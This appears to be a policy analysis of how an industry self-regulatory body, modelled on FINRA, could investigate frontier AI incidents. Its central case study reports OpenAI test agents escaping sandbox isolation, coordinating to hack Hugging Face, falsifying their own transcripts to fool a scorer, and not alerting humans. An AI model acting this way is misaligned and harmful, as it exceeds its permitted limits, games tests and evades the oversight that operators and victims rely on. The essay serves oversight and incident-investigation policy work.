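# How an industry body could investigate AI safety incidents and bind its members to the lessons

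## What a FINRA-like body for AI would be

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for the companies in an industry. Those companies fund it, and a government agency supervises it. The best-known American SRO is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2026 several people and companies proposed a similar body for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The proposers included Google, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind and, according to press reports, the US Treasury Secretary.

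Most of what they proposed concerns tests that a model should pass before release. They pay far less attention to incidents, although frontier models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). After such an incident, somebody has to find out why it happened, and the other companies have to act on the findings. An SRO looks like a candidate for both jobs, since it can question its members and then change the rules for all of them. No SRO for AI seems to exist as of early December 2026, so "the AI body" refers to a hypothetical one.

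### How FINRA works

FINRA's power starts with compulsory membership. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains that FINRA is a brokerage's only registration option, so a firm that FINRA bars must leave the business. By contrast, a company that wants to list its shares can choose between the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, which are SROs with their own rulebooks. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

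FINRA writes the rules, on matters such as record-keeping, supervising employees and fraud, and the SEC can stop or change them. The SEC also sets terms for FINRA's board, where people from outside the industry must hold a majority. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) counts 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member.

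FINRA checks whether members follow the rules by monitoring their operations, examining them and investigating suspected violations. It can fine a firm, order it to pay restitution, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Rival firms that agree on how to do business normally risk an antitrust suit. Congress wrote the SRO structure into statute, which Thomas says lets FINRA hold thousands of competitors to a common standard without that risk. He expects an SRO to do the same for AI, where a company that invests more in safety releases its models later and loses customers.

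FINRA's record is flawed. Bernard Madoff ran his fraud inside the industry it polices, and FINRA created a whistleblower office only afterwards. Thomas replies that a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers but could hardly hide among the dozen or so members an AI body would have. He admits that with so few members, each would have a lot of influence.

The FINRA model has a more basic mismatch with AI incidents. FINRA investigates whether a member broke a rule, but an AI incident may break no rule because nobody foresaw it. Investigators would then do better to find out why it happened. FINRA's powers would help them do that, but its methods come from investigating rule violations.

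The design does not depend on finance or on the SEC, so the choice of supervisor (the agency that approves the SRO's rules, hears appeals from its decisions and can act in its place) is open. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the power grid, and Thomas adds futures trading and horse racing as fields where Congress has used the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them, but that can't be right as it stands, given these examples.

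### Other institutions that do part of the job

The obvious alternative is a government regulator. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration with power to block unsafe models. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give such an agency everything an SRO has, including industry funding and quick rulemaking, but he doubts that it would. A good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not pass laws that pay civil servants that much.

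His other argument is that a private board would be more independent. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but not the members of a private board. That independence is limited, though. In Thomas's own design, the supervisor approves the rules and the budget, can veto candidates for the board and hears appeals, and the supervisor answers to the president. The board could not be fired for an unwelcome finding, but the supervisor could still block a rule based on it.

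A voluntary association is much easier to set up, and AI already has one. The Frontier Model Forum coordinates risk management among its members, which in April 2026 included every major frontier laboratory except Elon Musk's xAI. Thomas calls it a "proto-SRO" and proposes that the new supervisor recognise it as a full SRO. For now it has no statute, no supervisor and no power to make companies join, and members can leave if they dislike its questions.

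Licensed auditors check a company against standards that someone else has set, and in most such schemes several auditors compete for the work. California's bill SB-813 would license "independent verification organizations" on this model, and their approval would give a company some protection from liability. Thomas objects to a related academic proposal on the grounds that the licensing body would have to repeat the auditors' work, because it would need to run its own tests to know that their results are valid. An auditor who learns something at one client has no power to make the next company act on it.

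An accident board has no such power either, by design. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents in the United States, determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline or order it to do anything. This makes it easier for people to talk to its investigators, who cannot punish their employer. An SRO that investigated incidents could also punish its members, so the engineers it interviewed might be less open. But it could go beyond recommendations and issue binding guidance, which members could ignore only at the risk of sanctions.

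### The proposals of 2026

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published the first of his two articles on 29 April. He wanted Congress to create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join the SRO. The SRO would deal with catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. In his worked example, a developer commits an easily recognised violation by deploying a model without finishing the required biological-risk tests, and the SRO suspends the model and fines the company. He uses the term "near miss" only to explain why courts would struggle to award damages for one.

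Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a body with the same structure, called a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Companies would become members once they had developed a frontier model. A model would initially qualify if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic done), until someone devised a test based on capability. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as possible supervisors. It lists FINRA, the grid body and the American Medical Association as precedents. The last is an odd choice because the association is a voluntary professional body and doesn't license doctors.

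Google wants a common framework for reporting incidents, and the FARO would verify that a company has an incident response plan before it releases a model. Google doesn't specify who would investigate when the plan fails, and its proposed audit rules would hinder an investigator. Auditors would see "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", such as model cards (the summaries developers publish about their models). Companies could correct problems before the auditor finalised the report, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. This may be reasonable for a yearly check of procedures, but someone trying to learn why a model attacked another company's servers needs the raw record of that day, and nobody can define in advance which parts of it will matter.

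Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the idea famous in his 14 July essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an industry-funded Standards Body with independent technical experts on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, models would have to pass them to enter the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation became serious enough. Hassabis covers incidents in one sentence, where he says laboratories would work with the body on "any critical post-release vulnerabilities". He told Axios that he wanted the body running "before year-end".

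Three days later the idea had apparently reached the White House. Eastland and Cook reported in Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-like regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The administration wanted a steadier approach than it had used the previous month, when export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models. The reporters could not determine which tests the plan would require, who would pay, or what exactly the SEC would do, and their account does not discuss incidents.

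Thomas's second article, of 30 July, is the most detailed of the proposals. He observes that enforcement is the least developed part of them all and tries to develop it. Enforcement staff, separate from the people who design the tests, would audit developers from data selection to monitoring after release. Models that a company uses only internally would also have to pass the tests. Each developer would name safety officers, who would sit on a committee modelled on one at the grid body that can flag emerging risks directly to the board. An investigator could build on all of this, but the article contains no procedure for opening a case after an incident, keeping the evidence or publishing a cause.

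The gap matters because pre-release tests can come too late. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Such a model may be weeks from release, or its developer may never intend to release it. Access is a related worry. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that outside evaluators now see models at the company's discretion, release by release and under non-disclosure agreements. The three want any agreement with the laboratories to guarantee access to internal systems as well, and to settle, before the first sensitive finding, who may see what. Their proposal is about evaluation, but an investigator who arrives after an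 incident would need the same guarantees even sooner.

### The FRONTIER Act's different route

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), relies on licensed verifiers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The verifiers are "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) licensed under the act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Fathom, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the aim is a competitive marketplace of IVOs.

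A developer's duties would grow with its size. According to PolicyRisk, a developer counts as "large" if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The thresholds for "very large" are $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively. According to BillTrack50, an IVO would continually assess very large developers and judge whether their own risk frameworks are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to report incidents.

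Several parties here split the work that an SRO would do alone. The company writes its framework, a verifier assesses it, and the government receives the powers of compulsion. A verifier might well discover the cause of an incident at its client, but only the government could turn that finding into a duty for other companies.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

Hassabis's deadline is about to pass. The industry instead has a voluntary accord that Trump signed in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. It mainly calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump speaks of "self-policing", according to AP. In October he also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with 120 days to make recommendations. Among other things, it is to review how AI companies report breaches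 and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

The name follows Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed in late September. The order tells the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI, so in a federal document it does not mean a machine that surpasses human beings. The Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models, which Thomas would make the supervisor, was also renamed, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*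 relayed a report that three of the unit's senior officials would move to the White House, which would bring the most likely supervisor closer to the president.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and 67 there plus 290 in the House to override a veto (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Even if every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and eleven, along with about thirty House Republicans, to override a veto. Wiblin sees some signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win that much support.

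An SRO is not what the new majority is asking for. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) goes through more than a dozen bills and frameworks, and the law firm describes none that would create one. It works by example, so an obscure bill could have escaped it, but the better-known plans all put the authority elsewhere:

- Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, and Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, Lau and colleagues report.
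- Jacobs and two colleagues published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November, with incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers for the government. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said.
- Anthropic's draft bill would have developers report major incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to regular review by evaluators registered there, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
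- Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to hold a federal charter as national banks do, under a new government authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that this is a framework and not yet a bill.

A new House caucus on AI safety is the closest thing to an investigating body. Its members intend to respond quickly when a system malfunctions and to assess the causes, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas and would depend on what companies chose to tell it.

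Jacobs's objection fits the September accord better than it fits FINRA, whose supervisor can overrule it. But the objection shows how supporters would have to argue for an SRO bill in this Congress. Thomas suggests a stopgap that needs no new law. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with protection from antitrust suits. This body could begin to investigate, but it could not compel anyone to answer its questions.

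### The steps of an investigation

The events at issue are mainly what US agencies have since October called control incidents. In a control incident an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator set. Near misses, which created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one, belong with them. Every step of an investigation needs some legal power, and the private nondelegation doctrine, a rule of US constitutional law, allows a private body to exercise regulatory power only under a government agency's authority and review. From first notice to binding rule, the steps are these:

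1. A member of the AI body, or somebody outside the company, gives notice of an incident or near miss.
2. The body decides whether to open a case and who will investigate.
3. Investigators secure and read the logs, the stored record of what the model and its surrounding software did.
4. They demand the records and testimony that the member has not volunteered.
5. They protect trade secrets, users' data and the people who spoke candidly.
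6. They establish causes, partly by replay, which means running the same model again in a copy of the incident's environment.
7. They publish what they found.
8. The body turns the findings into binding guidance, with the supervisor's approval.

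## How AI incidents are reported and investigated today

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated the breach itself and invited outside researchers to study part of it. It did both voluntarily, so the case is a good test of how much an investigation can reveal when the company under investigation sets the terms.

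### The breach and the warnings before it

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. Each agent's environment should have isolated it from the internet and the other agents. The agents got out through flaws in an internal software service, coordinated on an improvised message board and entered Hugging Face with leaked credentials and further exploits. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the production workers behind Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

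OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. It lists these events:

- **26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.
- **5 July:** After agents had overloaded the software service and knocked it out, responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.
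- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
- **19 July:** Another alarm went off, this time about activity inside OpenAI's own network. A day later responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event.

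OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed the break-in on 21 July, ten days after it began and eight weeks after OpenAI's own staff had first seen the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. It also believes that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but no outsider has confirmed this.

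The events of 5 July were already a control incident under the definition that US agencies adopted in October, because agents had seized a system meant to limit their internet access. But the agents had not yet harmed another company, and OpenAI handled the matter as a security fault. It reported the vulnerability to the software's maker, fixed what it had found and continued testing. An outside body that heard about it that week would have had six days to ask questions before the attack on Hugging Face began.

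### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI brought in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike early on to help validate its findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI, assisting its lawyers. The more independent review came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which does research on AI safety. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined them as a contractor. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

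METR had just published a proposal for such work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the investigation. The researchers would try to identify the motives behind the behaviour and how they arose in training.

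The agreement of 29 July was narrower. It listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question to be included. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. It also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far security was compromised, and how well OpenAI investigated and made repairs.

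OpenAI also chose the period METR reviewed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. On either account, the period excluded the sighting in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July.

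METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR gave OpenAI more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. OpenAI allowed thirty, and METR paraphrased others. The two sides agreed on a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is useful because readers who cannot see the missing passages at least learn whether the investigators thought they mattered.

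METR acknowledges in a footnote that it depends on good relations with AI companies and knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders next time. It writes that this affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation will face the same problem, but an SRO would not need one.

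### How the investigators got the records

The visit was originally planned to last two days. At the start, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board with 1.2 million entries. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not reach confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the material was.

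On 3 August METR proposed a broader set of records. It was also willing to publish quickly on the existing records if it could state their limits, and OpenAI chose that option because gathering the rest would take much longer. OpenAI invited the METR team back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had assembled the existing data. During that visit the investigators searched their transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity.

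OpenAI then arranged a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts. This time it had selected them with a simple search for any agent that had touched the message board, so the selection no longer depended on someone's judgment of relevance. METR drew 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. Nearly all the others also came from agents in the set. METR concluded that it now had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

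The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the first two days would have missed this and drawn on less than a third of the record. OpenAI deserves credit for going back twice, especially as its own check had exposed the gap. But it had no obligation to run that check or to act on the result.

The team spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. It could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

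### What they concluded about scale and motive

METR counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The rest ran on a version of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol that lacked some of its usual safeguards.

The agents' motive is harder to establish. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, wrote that they were essentially trying to steal the answers to the test. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the intended way, so an agent given one of these could pass only by cheating. The agents soon discovered how to generate the correct answers. According to their reasoning, however, they expected the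 scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. They went to Hugging Face to look for clues about how to get past this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched the check on.

METR supports this with an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, so most expressed both. When an AI system picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. It seems well established that the agents were trying to cheat, but the ranking of the two motives is less certain.

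In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Across all the transcripts, METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified command results. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning around them was about fooling the automatic scorer. METR saw only rare and weak signs that agents tried to hide from people.

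### What they could not determine

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so neither the investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could use it. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant the investigators could not run it again to see how often the behaviour recurred or what would have prevented it.

They could not fully trust the records either. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the system that stored it. METR considers it unlikely that agents altered the entries but cannot rule it out. Many transcripts had gaps because the agents' environments had reset, and some may have ended early. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

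The most awkward limitation is that METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), far more than three people could read in six days. The AI analysts made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart and inventing differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one, and the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. METR found no deliberate lie in its analysts' work but doubts that it would have noticed one. It says it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI help.

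Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. The two documents therefore corroborate each other less than their joint release might suggest. The account of the missed warnings and the repairs is OpenAI's own. It was candid, though, and included the decision in June to let the run continue, which outsiders might otherwise never have learned about.

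### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told a hearing of the California Assembly on 10 August that the company had gone through 141,000 logs of its own tests. It found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). An outside evaluator had left the tests connected to the internet by mistake, so the models had not broken out of anything. The organisations they entered had names similar to those in the exercise. Anthropic halted the tests, notified the victims and asked an outside group to review the matter.

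Anthropic disclosed these intrusions on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that they dated back to April, so the oldest had gone unreported for about three months. A reporting deadline would not have shortened this delay. Deadlines normally run from when a company discovers an incident, and Anthropic discovered these only when it searched its records.

Other cases came to light in different ways. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed on 4 August that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real accounts and services during its tests. The letter also mentions a separate incident identified by Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI. Meta disclosed an intrusion of its own. The public learned of another incident from journalists, more than three months after it happened. Mission Local relays a September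 report by Reuters that tied OpenAI to the incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The report can be short. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists its contents as the date and nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

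The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model, again if this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

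A catastrophic risk means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

At the August hearing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold and that the companies had disclosed their incidents voluntarily. He did not say which condition was missing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, pointed to the test of 50 casualties or $1 billion, but that test defines only the first kind of incident. The two kinds that require an injury do not fit, since nobody was hurt. It is less clear whether the breach fits the deception category. METR found that agents frequently reasoned about evading automated security checks, including OpenAI's, and ExploitGym tests hacking ability rather than deception.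 On the other hand, the agents made little effort to deceive people, and the state would have had to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

A lower threshold might not have brought earlier notice of the breach. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach at Hugging Face on 20 July and went public the next day, two weeks before a 15-day deadline. Any earlier report would have had to concern the events that came before the breach. If the attempt to seize the software service had been reportable from 5 July, the deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack was over. Only a duty triggered by the sighting of 26 May would have required a report to the state before July.

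The public would not have seen such a report anyway, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act (Counsel Stack). Cal OES or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, Cal OES will publish a report about the incidents it receives (CalMatters, 2025). Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would have received under SB 53.

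SB 53 does not require an outside investigation. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required yearly third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now calls for a stronger SB 53, according to Mission Local.

New York and Illinois have also passed reporting laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315 respectively. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act is modelled on California's law and also leaves the investigation to the company.

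The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death, a violation of fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

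Unlike SB 53, the code also expects the company to include a root cause analysis, but the company carries out that analysis itself. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, but it doesn't have to do any of this after an incident. The rules also probably don't cover a case like the Hugging Face breach, because they apply to models on the European market and OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the attack.

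Voluntary channels exist alongside these laws. The federal Super Intelligence Force has demanded that developers disclose incidents to it. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, has made a proposal called SAFE.

### Where consent stopped

With OpenAI's cooperation, an account of what the agents did was ready within seven weeks of the attack, and outsiders had checked it against most of the record. OpenAI's researchers explained the data in person and raised the usage limits on its models so that the analysis could finish. Without that help, an adversarial investigator would probably not have finished sooner.

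Nobody outside OpenAI checked the company's own conduct. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the California hearing that the company was not evaluating its own work, and he cited CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood. But METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised their work but told Mission Local that "it did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". Some of the most useful lessons for other developers probably concern those failures, such as why on-call staff let the run continue in June and why the May sighting never reached the people who could have acted on it.

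One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral party to investigate, with access like the National Transportation Safety Board's and full control over what it publishes.

Public officials had less success than METR when they asked for the evidence. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI to request its logs, though a letter from a single member of Congress cannot compel an answer. OpenAI replied on 31 August by referring him to its conference talk, its blog and the published reports. In a second letter, Casar's office called this response insufficient and complained that the company had still not released the logs.

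State attorneys general have more leverage. In early August, a group of 15 led by Iowa's Brenna Bird directed OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion, MLex (2026) reported. They warned that the company may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened his own investigation. These officials can eventually compel a company to hand over records, but their job is to find out whether it broke the law. They cannot turn what they learn about OpenAI's testing into a rule for Anthropic or Meta.

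## Who should investigate, and what should open a case

Perhaps a dozen members would pay for the AI body's work, and all of them compete with the company under investigation. Rivals might want a harsh report that delays a competitor's next model, or a mild one, because a strict finding could lead to a rule that binds them as well. Thomas expects competition to help, since each rule burdens some developers more than others and somebody will always gain from enforcing it. That may be true once a rule exists, but after an unforeseen incident there is often no rule to enforce, and the members may all prefer not to create one.

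### What went wrong at FINRA and its predecessor

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), regulated stockbrokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, a 1994 paper by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks the dealers almost never used the odd eighths, so the gap between their buying and selling prices was at least 25 cents. Dealers profit from this gap, and the pattern suggested they were colluding to keep it wide.

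The Justice Department and the SEC investigated. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers, who had gained too much influence over how it regulated them. Under the settlement, people from outside the industry had to hold at least half the seats on the NASD's board. The NASD also had to let its regulatory staff decide which matters to investigate and spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. It had already moved regulation into a separate subsidiary, on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman.

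The staff's freedom to choose cases is probably the most useful of these reforms for an AI body. Christie and Schultz could expose the NASD because they had recorded price quotes to work from, whereas the evidence of an AI incident is on the developer's own servers. If the AI body ignored a problem, outsiders might never notice.

Madoff's fraud exposed different weaknesses. He had been chairman of Nasdaq, and his brokerage belonged to the NASD and then to FINRA. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that its examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. But Madoff ran the fraud through his investment advisory business, and FINRA had no jurisdiction over investment advisers. FINRA's board already had more public governors than industry ones when he confessed in December 2008, but that had not made its examiners follow up leads. The SEC, a government agency, did no better. Its inspector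 general found that it had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never investigated him thoroughly.

An AI body would need wide jurisdiction for the same reason. It should be able to question a member about models it uses only internally and about the contractors who run its tests.

### Safeguards for an industry-funded investigator

Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats than the industry. Member companies would elect the industry governors together, so that no company had a seat by right, and governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years. A new governor would need approval from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but this approval rule would also let companies block a candidate who had been tough on them.

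A board like this should be good enough to vote on rules, but it is less suited to overseeing a case against one member. If only the governor from that company stood aside, governors from its competitors would still judge it. It would be simpler to have only the independent governors oversee all investigations.

Thomas proposes funding the investigators through a levy on the providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. A statute would set the levy's minimum and maximum as percentages of spending on computing. No developer could then threaten to withhold its fee. The money would still come from close to the industry. Google is both a frontier developer and a large cloud provider, while Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. The levy protects investigators mainly because payment is compulsory and no payer sets the amount.

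The supervisor could use its power over the budget to underfund an investigation it disliked. A reserve that the chief investigator can spend without further approval would make this harder. A single case can be expensive, since investigators may need AI models to read the logs.

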